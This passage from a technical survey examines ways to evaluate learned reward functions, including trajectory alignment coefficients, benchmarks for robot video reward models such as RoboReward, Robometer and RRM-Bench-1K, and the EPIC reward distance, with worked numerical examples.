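Muslimani and colleagues tested this with 11 reinforcement learning practitioners. The task was Hungry-Thirsty, a small grid world where an agent must find food and water. Earlier studies had shown that experts often write bad rewards for it. Participants saw a ranking of 12 trajectories, described as a domain expert's, and repeatedly chose the better of two reward functions. They picked the one that trained better policies 65% of the time when they saw only the functions, 93% when they also saw the coefficients, and 95% when a plot of the rankings was added. Average workload on a seven-point scale was 3.19 with the functions alone, 1.96 with the coefficients, and 1.83 with the plot as well.

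The sample of eleven people was small, and in most pairs one reward was clearly better. In 11 of the 12 pairs, policies trained on the worse reward had an average final return below 2, while those trained on the better one averaged between about 30 and 52. The study therefore shows that the coefficient helps people avoid rewards that fail badly, but not that it can distinguish between two decent ones. The ranking also came from the task's performance measure, so it lacked the inconsistencies of a real expert's ranking.

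Twelve trajectories may be enough to rank reward functions roughly. The researchers scored 54 reward functions on small sets of trajectories and on a set of 1,200, then compared the resulting rankings. Kendall's correlation averaged 0.83 with 12 trajectories, 0.93 with 25 and 0.98 with 100. If there are no ties, a correlation of 0.83 means that about one pair of reward functions in twelve is ordered differently in the two rankings.

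Harder tasks need more preference data. In Gran Turismo, Ma and colleagues used the coefficient to discard unpromising rewards before training, calculating it from the preferences of a model that judged the driving from video and recorded data. The coefficient needed about 100 preferences to predict clearly better than chance which trained driver the model would prefer. Their system had collected at most 40 in a run, so they concluded that the filter probably had little effect.

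### From a score to a training objective

*The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts* (Muslimani, Du and colleagues, January 2026) first reports a harder user study. Eleven practitioners set the eight weights of a reward for Lunar Lander, a task in which an agent lands a simulated spacecraft. Six of them saw the coefficient after every change, and five saw only the returns of the trajectories. Agents trained on the first group's rewards landed on the pad 63% of the time, compared with 20% for the second group (p = 0.042). The standard error of the second figure was also 20 percentage points, which with five people is possible only if one person's reward worked nearly every time and the other four almost never did. The result is encouraging, but replacing a couple of the participants could have changed it.

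Even with the coefficient, people adjusted the weights 44 times on average. The researchers therefore had a program do the adjusting. The coefficient itself is no use for this, because it moves in jumps as pairs change order and gives no gradient to follow. They replaced it with a smooth version:

$$\tilde\sigma_{TAC} = \mathbb{E}\left[y \tanh\left(\alpha\left(G(\tau_1) - G(\tau_2)\right)\right)\right]$$

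The label $y$ is 1 if the person preferred $\tau_1$ and −1 if they preferred $\tau_2$. The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, maps any difference in returns to a value between −1 and 1, and a larger $\alpha$ makes the curve more like a step function.

Training on the smooth coefficient differs from the usual Bradley–Terry training mainly in how it treats bad mistakes. Suppose $\alpha$ is 1 and the reward scores the dispreferred trajectory 3 higher than the preferred one. The slope of the smooth coefficient there is about 0.01, so the pair hardly affects training. The Bradley–Terry slope is 0.95, so the pair has a large effect. Ignoring such pairs helps if the labels are wrong, but if the reward is wrong, its worst mistakes go mostly uncorrected.

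Training on the smooth coefficient helped in Gran Turismo. The researchers labelled 1,429 pairs of solo drives by lap time and learned the reward's weight for progress along the track. Bradley–Terry training settled on a weight of 0.5, because the pairs it got wrong cancelled out the others, while training on the smooth coefficient reached 7.0. Agents' best laps averaged 277.7 seconds with the Bradley–Terry reward and 270.7 seconds with the other. On Lunar Lander and Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the methods did not differ significantly. In Hopper, both led to returns of about 1,000, compared with 2,540 for agents trained on the true reward. A reward trained on the smooth coefficient also needs testing on fresh pairs, since a high coefficient on the training pairs shows only that the training worked.

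### Using the coefficient when training costs too much

Researchers also use the coefficient in benchmarks, where they compare the learned reward's rankings with the true reward's instead of a person's. Kharyal, Muslimani and Taylor (2026), in *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error*, did this for simulated walking robots alongside policy training. Their method generally had better coefficients than the other methods, and its policies matched or beat theirs. They also collected ratings from eight people, who often scored attempts differently even when the true returns were similar. The coefficient can therefore change when a learned reward is compared with the people whose preferences it should capture instead of with a benchmark's true reward.

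*Specifying Reward Functions for RL Without Environment Sampling* (Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and Brunskill, September 2026) evaluated learned rewards with the coefficient instead of training policies on them. Its tasks were pandemic restrictions, insulin dosing and motorway traffic. Training a policy on every candidate reward would have been impractical, since a single insulin episode lasts 5,760 steps. The paper instead ranked 500 trajectories under the learned reward and the true reward and compared the two rankings. For one insulin objective, a language model that wrote the reward directly from a realistic description scored 0.27, while the paper's method, which learns from preferences between imagined outcomes, scored 0.85.

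Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that the coefficient is informative because it covers the whole ranking, provided the trajectories are numerous and diverse. They took theirs from successive stages of a policy trained on the true reward. These trajectories cover a good range of quality, but a policy trained on a faulty reward may behave in ways that none of those stages did. For example, the earlier reward that rises again beyond 1 m from the goal would rank parked positions perfectly if all of them were within that distance. Muslimani and colleagues advise collecting trajectories from agents partly trained on different rewards, which makes the set less likely to miss such behavior.

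### Building a ranking from expert behaviour

People find it tedious to rank many attempts of intermediate quality. Wang, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Model Evaluation via Automatically-Ranked Policy Alignment*, generate the intermediate cases automatically. Their Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient starts from pairs of trajectories with a shared starting state, and takes six steps:

1. Estimate the expert's action values from the preferred trajectories. The value $Q_E(s,a)$ is the expected true return from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards. An imitation-learning algorithm estimates it without first recovering the reward.
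2. Train a first policy, $\pi_1$, to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Improve the policy repeatedly by shifting probability towards actions with high expert values:

$$\pi_{k+1}(a|s) \propto \pi_k(a|s)\exp\left(Q_E(s,a)/\alpha\right)$$

4. Keep $K$ policies whose estimated values are roughly evenly spaced, and treat their order in the chain as the correct ranking.
5. Run each policy several times from each starting state, and rank the policies by their average return under the candidate reward.
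6. Calculate Spearman's correlation between the two rankings for each starting state, and average the results.

On the line at 1 m, moving towards the goal has an expert value of 7.29, and standing still for one step has 6.56. If the first policy moves 20% of the time and $\alpha$ is 0.5, the next three do so 52%, 82% and 95% of the time. Spearman's correlation then depends on how many places each policy is out of position, a difference $d_k$ for policy $k$:

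$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_k d_k^2}{K(K^2-1)}$$

With five policies, swapping two neighbours gives 0.9, and moving the best policy to last place gives 0. The method involves no reinforcement learning on the candidate reward, but step 5 requires a simulator or a robot to run the policies on.

The researchers tested five rewards on two tasks. In DoorKey, an agent in a grid world must fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. In HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner must move forward fast. Two of the rewards added a bonus for an unrelated second objective.

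| Candidate reward | Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, both tasks | Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, DoorKey | Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient, HalfCheetah |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| True reward with shaping | 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 |
| Small bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.64 | 0.75 |
| Large bonus for a second goal | 1 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| Constant (DoorKey) or random (HalfCheetah) | −1 | −0.94 | −0.93 |

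The newer measure separates the rewards much better, but the comparison put the older one at a disadvantage. Every pair used to test the older measure compared a fully trained policy with a half-trained one, so all the pairs tested the same easy distinction. That probably also explains why a random reward scored −1 instead of something near 0, since a reward that happened to favour the weaker policy would get every pair wrong. Muslimani and colleagues recommend varied trajectories for this reason. The gain may therefore come mostly from the intermediate policies, which the older coefficient could also rank. The order of quality in the table reflects how the researchers built the rewards, not how well policies trained on them performed.

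### If the preferred behaviour is not optimal

The method assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one expert policy that is optimal under the true reward. Wang, Ou and colleagues consider this plausible because the preferred trajectories are the best available evidence of what people want. The assumption suits a dataset of expert demonstrations paired with poor attempts, but it suits ordinary preference data much less well, since the better of two clips can still be bad and the same clip may win one comparison and lose another.

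A flawed expert also makes the reference ranking wrong. If everyone in the preferred group takes a small detour, the last policy in the chain takes it too. A policy in the middle of the chain may use the direct route more often and earn a higher true return. The true reward would then score lower for ranking that policy first, and a reward that favours detours would score higher.

Even a perfect expert doesn't guarantee a correct chain. An exact update can lower the true value from some states, although Wang, Ou and colleagues state that it raises the value from every state. The update scores an action by what the expert would earn after it, but the updated policy still makes its own mistakes. Suppose an agent can take a safe route worth 9 or a long route on which an expert earns 10. The long route involves 100 decisions, and each wrong one lowers the return by 0.2. An agent that chooses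 at random everywhere earns 9 on the safe route and 0 on the long one, or 4.5 on average. After one update with $\alpha = 1$, it takes the long route 73% of the time but still gets 45% of the decisions there wrong, and its average return falls to 3.1.

The true reward scored 0.98 and 0.99 in the two test tasks, which suggests that the chains were nearly correct. Outside a benchmark, there is no true reward to check against. The researchers warn that the chain becomes unreliable when there is too little data to estimate the expert's values, and that a high score is evidence for a reward only on behaviour like that in the data.

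### Ranking everything or only the best

Both coefficients penalise a swap of the two best attempts as much as a swap of the two worst. But training pushes an agent towards the behaviours that the reward scores highest, so ranking errors among those do the most damage. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) analysed this effect in language models. A reward that ranked the top 10% of responses correctly and misgraded the rest came close to the best achievable results at moderate levels of optimisation. Errors at the top were the main cause of overoptimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while true performance falls.

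A stricter test is whether the reward ranks the best response above all the alternatives. *RMGAP* (2026), a language-model benchmark, reports this as best-of-N accuracy. If a reward ranks the best response above each alternative 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it ranks that response above all three alternatives only 73% of the time. The alternatives need to include bad responses that the reward might overrate, because a test with only good responses can't show whether a bad one would score higher than all of them.

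The argument for ranking all the outcomes, not only the best one, is that an agent early in training needs a reward that separates bad attempts from slightly better ones. The lower ranks also matter if the best outcome becomes unreachable, since the reward that swapped B and C would then favor the worse of the two.

How far down the ranking errors matter depends on where the policy starts. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss et al., 2026) showed, for a simplified model of language-model training, that errors are usually harmless on outputs that the policy almost never produces, and on outputs that score below the policy's initial average unless those outputs are actually among the best. Scoring a mediocre output too low can even help, by keeping the policy from settling on it. Ranking measures that accounted for the harm of each error usually predicted training results better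 than plain accuracy, though the correlation could still be weak. By the same reasoning, a robot that starts with random movements has a very low initial average, so few of the reward's errors are on outputs below it. A language model that already writes well can tolerate far more errors among low-ranked outputs, but a reward with very high overall accuracy can still make a few errors among the top-ranked outputs that train a bad policy.

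## Testing reward models that score robot videos

Researchers also use ranking tests to evaluate general-purpose robot reward models, which can score many tasks from a video and a written instruction. Most are vision-language models, which process images and text together, that have been further trained on robot recordings. Given a video of a robot arm and the instruction "put the mug in the sink", such a model may return the probability that the robot succeeded, a grade for the attempt, or an estimate of progress at each frame. Some can also compare two videos and pick the better attempt.

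### RoboReward and Robometer

In *RoboReward*, Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026) trained a model that grades a whole attempt from 1 (no relevant change) to 5 (every requirement met). Public robot datasets consist mostly of successes, so the researchers made failures out of them. In some cases they kept the video and changed the instruction, so that a video of a robot putting a pepper in a pot became a failed attempt to clean the pot. In others they cut the video before the robot had finished. They also added natural successes and failures from RoboArena, a project in which people choose tasks for robots and score the results. RoboReward has versions with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

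In *ROBOMETER*, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues (2026) trained a model that estimates progress and the probability of success at each frame, and can also compare two videos. Its training data include more than a million recordings from 21 robot platforms. For a successful recording, the progress target is the frame's position in the video, so it is 0.5 halfway through. Failed attempts have no such target, so the developers paired them with successes at the same task and trained the model to prefer the successes. Other pairs contrast a video that matches the instruction with one that doesn't, or a video that plays forward with one that partly rewinds.

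### The usual measures

The most common test of a progress estimate is value-order correlation, or VOC. It is the correlation between a frame's position in the video and the value $v_t$ that the model gives it:

$$\text{VOC} = \text{corr}\left((1, 2, \dots, T),\ (v_1, v_2, \dots, v_T)\right)$$

Some researchers calculate value-order correlation (VOC) with Pearson's correlation, which measures how closely the values follow a straight line, and others use Spearman's, which compares only their order. Both range from −1 to 1. Researchers normally calculate VOC on successful videos, where later frames should show more progress.

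A program that ignores the video and counts elapsed time gets a perfect score. Suppose the mass on the line is at 1, 0.6, 0.3 and 0 m in four successive frames. The program returns 0, 0.33, 0.67 and 1, so its Pearson VOC is 1. Correct progress values of 0, 0.4, 0.7 and 1 score 0.997, and the true reward, which is 0 until the last frame, scores only 0.77. The program's output would also keep rising after a setback, but this flaw doesn't show up in videos of steady success.

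For grades, the usual measure is the mean absolute error, the average distance between the model's grade $\hat r_i$ and the human grade $r_i$:

$$\text{MAE} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i - r_i|$$

If all five grades were equally common, a model that always answered 3 would have a mean absolute error of 1.2. This measure also doesn't show whether a model ranks attempts correctly. For two attempts with true grades of 5 and 3, predictions of 4 and 4 have the same error as predictions of 4 and 2, but only the second pair shows which attempt was better.

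Kendall's tau does measure order. Robot benchmarks use it to compare the models' final scores with the true quality of several attempts at one task, usually in a simpler version than tau-b:

$$\tau_a = \frac{P - Q}{\text{number of pairs}}$$

As before, $P$ counts the pairs in the right order and $Q$ those in the wrong order. A tie adds nothing to the numerator but counts in the denominator. The clock gives every attempt the same final score, so its $\tau_a$ is 0.

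### Large errors behind a good average

RoboRewardBench contains 2,831 videos from 14 types of robot, with human-checked grades. Lee and colleagues used it to test 22 models, including the leading general-purpose models of late 2025. The larger RoboReward model had the lowest error, 0.665, followed by GPT-5 mini with 0.691. The weakest model's error was 1.607, which is higher than the error from always answering 3 if grades were evenly spread.

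The errors varied widely between subsets of the benchmark. GPT-5's error was 0.81 overall, but 0.28 on one set of recordings and 1.37 on another. Even the larger RoboReward had an error of 1.39 on a set with a two-armed robot. Anyone choosing a model for a particular robot therefore needs to know the model's error on similar recordings. The overall error also weights each subset equally, so RoboArena supplies more than a third of the videos but, judging by the published averages, gets only about a twentieth of the weight.

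This weighting matters because RoboArena has the benchmark's natural failures. The other subsets began as successful demonstrations, and their failures come from the same relabelling and cutting that produced the training data. When Lee and colleagues trained the smaller RoboReward without the artificial failures, its overall error rose from 0.845 to 1.450, but its error on RoboArena hardly changed (0.806 to 0.797). They conclude that the artificial failures help the model generalise beyond RoboArena's single robot platform. The model may also have learned to recognise failures that this procedure creates, and the benchmark can't separate the two explanations.

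### Ranking attempts on unfamiliar robots

Robometer's developers collected a test set of 976 trajectories in six datasets from three universities. None of these trajectories was in the training data of any model they compared. For each task, the set includes failed, mediocre and successful attempts. Robometer reached a $\tau_a$ of about 0.65, compared with 0.50 for the better of the two RoboReward models.

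An experiment on the same test set shows that VOC reveals little about this ability. Robometer's developers trained one version on progress targets alone, a second on progress targets and preference pairs, and a third on both, with failed attempts included in the pairs.

| Training | VOC | Kendall's $\tau_a$ |
|---|---|---|
| Progress only | 0.93 | 0.31 |
| Progress and preferences | 0.95 | 0.54 |
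| Progress, preferences and failed attempts | 0.94 | 0.64 |

VOC barely moved while the ranking score doubled. A developer who looked only at VOC would have seen no reason to collect failures.

In *RynnValue*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) later used the same 976 trajectories to test a model that predicts how many seconds remain until the task is complete. Its labels come from the timestamps of more than 7,000 hours of recordings, so nobody has to compare attempts or mark progress. Such a model could learn to track elapsed time instead of progress on the task. To prevent this, the researchers picked frames at irregular intervals and often shuffled their order during training. The full model had an average $\tau_a$ of 0.704, which fell to 0.159 without shuffling and to 0.207 with evenly spaced frames.

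Huang and colleagues report that RynnValue beats Robometer, 0.704 to 0.655, averaged over six datasets. The lead depends on one dataset, recorded on a Trossen robot, where RynnValue scored a perfect 1.000 and Robometer 0.653. Averaged over the other five, Robometer is slightly ahead, 0.656 to 0.645. The two models therefore seem about equal on this test, which is still notable because RynnValue was trained without preference labels.

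### RoboValue and the rewind test

*RoboValue* (Liu, Du and colleagues, October 2026) is a benchmark with tests designed so that a model that only tracks elapsed time should fail. It has 2,792 test trajectories covering 15 simulated and 20 real tasks. One test plays a successful video forward and then backward as a single sequence, so values should rise in the first half and fall in the second. The score, called Cycle-VOC, is the average of the two halves' correlations with the expected order. A model that only tracks time scores 1 on the first half and −1 on the second, for an average of 0.

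TOPReward, which uses the probability a vision-language model gives to the task being complete, had a VOC of 0.94 in its larger version but a Cycle-VOC of only 0.25. Robometer did well on both, with a VOC of 0.86 and a Cycle-VOC of 0.89, which makes sense because its training included rewound videos.

A model can pass the rewind test by scoring each frame separately, so another test uses long tasks in which the robot returns to a similar-looking position after finishing more of the work. Robometer's correlation on this test was 0.02. Its developers had warned that it samples only a few frames and may miss key events in long tasks. OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored at least 0.90 on all three tests, after rounding. TOPReward's larger version scored 0.91 on the long tasks despite failing the rewind test, because a score that rises with time also does well when the robot keeps making progress.

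Liu and colleagues also recorded three continuations of the same mistake: the robot carries on, repairs the mistake, or tries to repair it and fails. The value should fall at the mistake. It should rise during a repair attempt, then keep rising if the repair works and fall if it doesn't. A recording counts as correct only if the value moves in the right direction at every stage. Guessing each direction by coin flip would score about 17%. The best model without a demonstration of the task, RoboFAC, scored 34%, and the best with one demonstration, a version of Robo-Dopamine, scored 39%.

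The reward models also often failed to distinguish the correct instruction from slightly altered ones. For each successful video, Liu and colleagues created four altered instructions by changing the object, action, placement or a constraint, then checked whether the correct instruction produced a larger gain in value than all four. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. Robometer was right 29% of the time, GPT-6.1 Sol 47%, and Flora-Rewarder, a model trained to grade both outcomes and individual steps, 70%.

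### RRM-Bench-1K

The most detailed test so far is RRM-Bench-1K (November 2026), which accompanies the survey of robot reward models by Liang and colleagues. It contains 1,117 videos of real robots attempting 52 tasks on five kinds of robot. All the failures happened naturally while learned policies controlled the robots. The researchers tested 27 evaluators: 19 specialised ones, seven general vision-language models, and one model that chooses between fixed answers.

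To build the labels, annotators divided each task into parts and marked when the robot completed, failed or undid each part. A program then turned these marks into a score over time. The score rises when the robot puts an object where it belongs and falls if the robot later knocks it out of place.

Four suites separate real success from things that usually accompany it:

- *Motion and effect.* A robot sweeps a rag across a table, but the stain remains.
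- *Right and wrong object or destination.* A robot picks up a product, carries it and releases it smoothly, but into the wrong basket.
- *Lasting and lost achievement.* A robot putting books back on a shelf knocks the whole shelf off the table.
- *Sufficient and insufficient view.* One camera shows where the object ended up, while a camera on the robot's wrist misses it.

The first three suites specify which situation should score higher but not by how much, so the benchmark can compare models that score on different scales. In the fourth, a model with too little visual evidence should decline to judge or become less certain.

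### Choosing good attempts

The best models' final scores are good enough to pick out successful attempts. Across 28 tasks where some attempts were more complete than others, GPT-6.1 Sol gave its highest final score to the most complete attempt in 85% of the tasks, compared with 75% for Flora-Rewarder and 38% for TOPReward. Choosing at random would pick the most complete attempt in 44% of them.

The researchers also ranked all the attempts by final score and kept the top tenth, as someone might do to select training data. Every attempt they kept with Robometer was a full success, compared with 93% for RoboReward, 90% for Flora-Rewarder and 47% for a random selection.

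RoboReward's result here looks inconsistent with RoboValue, where the smaller model scored a successful attempt above a failed one in only 28% of pairs. Ties probably explain part of the difference, because RoboValue counts a tie as an error and a model with only five grades produces many ties. Such a model can still be useful for selecting attempts if most of the attempts it gives the top grade are real successes.

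Failures that resemble successes are harder to filter out. The first two suites contain 34 failed attempts, and the researchers counted how many scored at least as high as a typical success at the same task. Flora-Rewarder scored one failure that high and Robometer scored three, but VLAC-Cut, a model trained on videos with failures and recoveries, scored seventeen that high, half of the total. With so few attempts, small differences between models could easily be due to chance, but a gap between one and seventeen is unlikely to be.

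### Detecting lost progress

No evaluator reliably detected lost progress. Liang and colleagues compared frames one second apart and kept the 17,381 transitions where the correct score changed. The correct score fell in 1,702 of these (9.8%). *Precision* is the share of an evaluator's predicted falls that were real, and *recall* is the share of real falls that it predicted. Predicting falls at random would give a precision of about 10%.

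| Evaluator | Precision, falls | Recall, falls | VOC | Kendall's $\tau_a$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoboReward-4B | 20.9% | 4.4% | 0.807 | 0.314 |
| Robometer-4B | 18.1% | 26.3% | 0.832 | 0.473 |
| RynnValue-4B | 15.3% | 50.7% | 0.459 | 0.419 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 17.2% | 47.2% | 0.915 | 0.572 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 27.6% | 26.8% | 0.695 | 0.261 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, whole video | 69.7% | 23.7% | 0.929 | 0.646 |
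| GPT-6.1 Sol, whole video | 73.6% | 24.4% | 0.898 | 0.695 |
| Elapsed time only | none predicted | 0% | 1.000 | 0 |

RynnValue's score dropped at half of the real falls, but about 85% of the falls it predicted were false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol was right about three-quarters of the time when it predicted a fall, but it missed three-quarters of the real ones. When researchers gave GPT-6.1 Sol two neighbouring frames at a time instead of the whole video, its recall rose to 35.5% and its precision dropped to 32.6%.

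VOC was a poor guide to this ability. The clock had the highest VOC and never predicted a fall. In 52 of 153 pairs of specialised evaluators, the one with the higher VOC was worse at detecting falls.

The test may make some models look worse than they are, for two reasons. First, about half of the falls in the labeled score come at the end of a failed attempt, when the labels withdraw the provisional credit they gave while the robot was trying. A model that gives no credit until the object is in place has none to withdraw, so its score doesn't fall, and the test counts this as a miss. Second, the test ran Robometer on eight frames per video and filled in the scores between them, so it could miss a short setback that happened between two of those frames. Robometer's developers recalculate the score at each new frame.

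These choices can't fully explain the result. Flora-Rewarder produced a new score every second, but its precision was only 17%. Drops and failed releases are visible setbacks, yet the general models that received whole videos registered only 12% to 39% of them.

Placing an object in the wrong location was even harder to detect. The same general models registered at most 6% of the benchmark's 54 falls of this kind. Some specialised models did better, but none registered more than half. A viewer can recognise a drop as a setback without knowing the task, but has to compare a wrong placement with the instruction to see that it isn't progress. This weakness can affect training, since CriticHack, a benchmark that trains policies on learned rewards, found that wrong-object failures can increase along with successes.

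Results were better when the robot undid something it had already achieved. Robometer's score fell in 55% of these cases, and the score from a newer Robo-Dopamine model fell in 68%. There were only 66 cases, from seven recordings, so one unusual recording could change these figures considerably. In the video where the shelf fell, the scores of five of the nine models plotted dropped almost to zero, but VLAC-Cut's score ended higher than it was before the fall.

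Many models' scores also tracked elapsed time more closely than task progress. In 131 recordings, the robot either lost progress at some point or never finished the task. Robometer's score correlated more strongly with elapsed time than with the correct score in 75% of these recordings, compared with 39% for GPT-6.1 Sol. However, the correlations with elapsed time and with the correct score were usually close. Robometer probably tracks time partly because its progress targets for successful videos are positions in time.

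Liang and colleagues conclude that the choice of evaluator should depend on its use. Filtering a dataset requires only a good ranking of finished attempts, which RoboReward can provide even though it misses nearly every loss of progress. A reward for each step must also decrease when the robot undoes its work.

### When the camera misses the outcome

Liang and colleagues compared videos of the same attempt from different cameras, so only the visible evidence changed. When the camera view was poor, 24 of 26 evaluators scored lower at detecting rises and falls. None of the evaluators could report that the view was insufficient.

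The question format explains some of the overconfidence. In 22 videos, the camera showed nothing relevant to the task. When shown two frames at a time, six of the seven general models reported progress in 55% to 99% of the transitions, but the prompt required them to choose between progress and regress, with no "can't tell" option. When the same models scored whole videos and could repeat a score, their scores stayed nearly flat, which is sensible when a video contains no evidence. The test still counted these flat scores as errors because the task was advancing out of view.

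More camera views can help if the model combines them well. With three synchronised views and two frames at a time, GPT-6.1 Sol's combined score for rises and falls increased from 0.635 to 0.727. This also beat a majority vote over its answers for each camera, so the gain came from more than having three chances to answer.

### The case for data on bad behaviour

Tian, Wu and Bajcsy (2026) argue in *Position* that robot reward models overrate poor behaviour because their training data contain too few examples of it. They want companies and laboratories to release recordings of failed, clumsy and unsafe attempts, which most of them now discard or keep private. Ordinary testing already produces plenty of failures, so the proposal doesn't require anyone to cause accidents deliberately.

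The first test compared human rankings of RoboArena videos with those of three models, each representing a common way of building a reward: ReWiND, which learns from artificially altered successes; GVL, which prompts a general vision-language model; and Robo-Dopamine, which fine-tunes one. On picking up and placing objects, the models' rankings matched people's on 72% to 77% of pairs. On tool-use tasks, agreement fell to between 52% and 62%, where guessing would give 50%. In a separate video, a robot had to lift a lid without hitting a bowl. The lid hit the bowl, but all three models continued to give high rewards.

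Part of the disagreement may arise because the researchers calculated the rankings by adding up the rewards over each video. If the rewards measure progress and the videos differ in length, a long failure can outscore a quick success, just as staying at 0.9 progress forever outscored finishing. Comparing final scores as well would show how much of the problem comes from the models.

Adding examples of failure to GVL's prompt provided a second piece of evidence. Written descriptions of typical failures made little difference. Adding videos of real failures improved accuracy by about 8% on simple tasks, and adding a reward for each moment of the failed attempt improved it by about 10% on pouring and tool use. All three conditions added failures, so they don't show whether the same number of successful examples would also have helped. The examples also came from the tasks being tested, so it's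 unclear how well a general collection of failures would work for new tasks.

Robometer's training experiment provides stronger support, because adding failed attempts raised $\tau_a$ from 0.54 to 0.64 on unfamiliar robots. The RoboReward experiment supports only the narrower point that artificial failures don't necessarily improve the grading of natural ones. RynnValue is the main evidence on the other side, because it matched Robometer's rankings without preference labels, using collections such as Open X-Embodiment that consist mostly of successful demonstrations. But it produced many false alarms on RRM-Bench-1K, even though it ranked finished attempts well.

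Tian and colleagues discuss several objections to collecting more examples of failures. Vision-language models have already processed many accidents in internet videos, but those videos rarely come with judgements about what a robot should have done. Cameras can't show forces or how firm a grip is, which Robometer's developers also list as a limitation. Tian and colleagues reply that people can recognise the failures in their study without this information. Another proposal is to estimate when a reward model is uncertain instead of collecting more failures. This would be useful, but it is hard to measure how often a model accepts bad behaviour without examples of it. Explicit rules could also check some requirements, such as avoiding a collision, but they have been hard to extend to open-ended tasks.

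The kind of failure data matters as well as the amount. VLAC-Cut was trained on videos that include failures and recoveries, with labels that let progress scores fall. Among specialised evaluators using a single camera, it had the best balance of precision and recall for detecting falls in progress, but it detected only 15% of those that followed a lost achievement. Liang and colleagues therefore suggest labelling failures by cause. Developers could then check separately whether new data improve detection of dropped objects, wrong destinations and lost achievements, without adding false alarms while the robot is making progress.

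## Measuring the distance to a known true reward

When a benchmark specifies the true reward, researchers can compare the learned reward with it directly, one transition at a time, instead of using human rankings and labels as a substitute. Simply subtracting one reward from the other would count harmless shaping and rescaling as errors, so Gleave and colleagues proposed a distance called Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). EPIC rewrites each reward so that the shaping cancels, then compares the results in a way that doesn't depend on scale.

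### Cancelling the shaping

EPIC replaces each reward with a canonical form, which uses two kinds of average. Let $m(x) = \mathbb{E}[R(x,A,S')]$ be the average reward for going from state $x$ to a random state $S'$ by a random action $A$. Let $\bar m = \mathbb{E}[m(S)]$ be the average of $m$ over random starting states $S$, which have the same distribution as $S'$ but are independent of it. The canonical form of the reward for a transition from $s$ to $s'$ is then

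$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma m(s') - m(s) - \gamma \bar m$$

We can check that shaping cancels by adding $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward and tracking the extra amount through each term. The last column gives the values when the mass on the line moves from 1 m to 0.6 m, with $\Phi(x) = -|x|$, $\gamma = 0.9$ and random positions drawn uniformly between −1 m and 1 m.

| Term | What shaping adds | On the line |
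|---|---|---|
| $R(s,a,s')$ | $\gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ | 0.460 |
| $\gamma m(s')$ | $\gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')] - \gamma\Phi(s')$ | 0.135 |
| $-m(s)$ | $\Phi(s) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$ | −0.550 |
| $-\gamma \bar m$ | $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)] - \gamma^2\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$ | −0.045 |
| Sum | 0 | 0 |

The terms in $\Phi(s)$, $\Phi(s')$ and $\gamma^2$ cancel. That leaves $\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S)] - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[\Phi(S')]$, which is zero because $S$ and $S'$ have the same distribution. A constant added to every reward also cancels.

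If a reward depends only on the current state, the canonical form simplifies to $\gamma\left(R(s') - \mathbb{E}[R(S)]\right)$. EPIC then compares only the two rewards' values at the state where each transition ends.

### Cancelling the scale

The evaluator then calculates both canonical rewards on many transitions, takes the Pearson correlation $\rho$ between them, and converts it to a distance:

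$$D_{EPIC} = \sqrt{\frac{1-\rho}{2}}$$

Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't change its correlation with another reward, so scale doesn't affect the distance. The distance is 0 for a correlation of 1, 0.1 for 0.98, 0.5 for 0.5, 0.71 for 0, and 1 for −1. The transitions come from a *coverage distribution* that the evaluator chooses, such as the transitions a robot produces while moving at random.

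Gleave and colleagues illustrate the result with rewards for a 3×3 grid. The reward Dense is a rescaled and shaped copy of Sparse, so their distance is 0 even though they look quite different on a map. The rewards Path and Cliff have a distance of 0.27, which corresponds to a correlation of 0.85. The same policy is best for both if the agent always moves where it intends to. If it sometimes slips, the best policy for Cliff takes the top row, with a penalty of 1, because the direct route risks a fall with a penalty of 4. Someone who trained a policy on each reward only in the grid without slipping would see identical behaviour and might wrongly conclude that the rewards were equivalent.

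A reward can be far from the true reward and still be harmless, though. On the line, the true reward is 1 within 5 cm of the goal. If the transitions end at positions spread evenly from −1 m to 1 m, the correlation between this reward and $-|x|$ is 0.38, and the distance is 0.56. Yet a mass that maximises $-|x|$ heads straight for the goal and stays there, so its regret is zero.

EPIC is quick to estimate. With 4,096 sampled transitions and 4,096 samples for the averages, 25 comparisons on a simulated point mass took 17 seconds, and the 95% intervals were at most 0.023 wide. Training three policies on each of the five rewards compared would have taken about four hours.

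### Return correlation and the nearest equivalent reward

Gleave and colleagues compared EPIC with two alternatives. For *episode return correlation*, the evaluator adds up the rewards of each recorded episode under both functions and takes the Pearson distance between the two sets of returns. This is simple and fast, and shaping makes no difference if the episodes are long and all start in the same state. If the starting states vary, shaping can move the distance almost anywhere between 0 and 1. Shaping both rewards with a potential that is huge at one starting state makes the returns depend almost entirely on where an episode started, so the distance approaches 0. It approaches 1 if the potential is added to one reward and subtracted from the other. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, which compares the order of returns, also requires a condition on starting states for this reason.

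On a point mass with random starting states, return correlation gave a distance of 0.56 between two equivalent rewards. It did better with Hopper, the simulated one-legged robot, where all the rewards had similar shaping. EPIC gave a distance of about 0.71, which means no correlation, between every running reward and every backflipping reward, even when both favoured the same direction. Return correlation gave smaller distances for those same-direction pairs.

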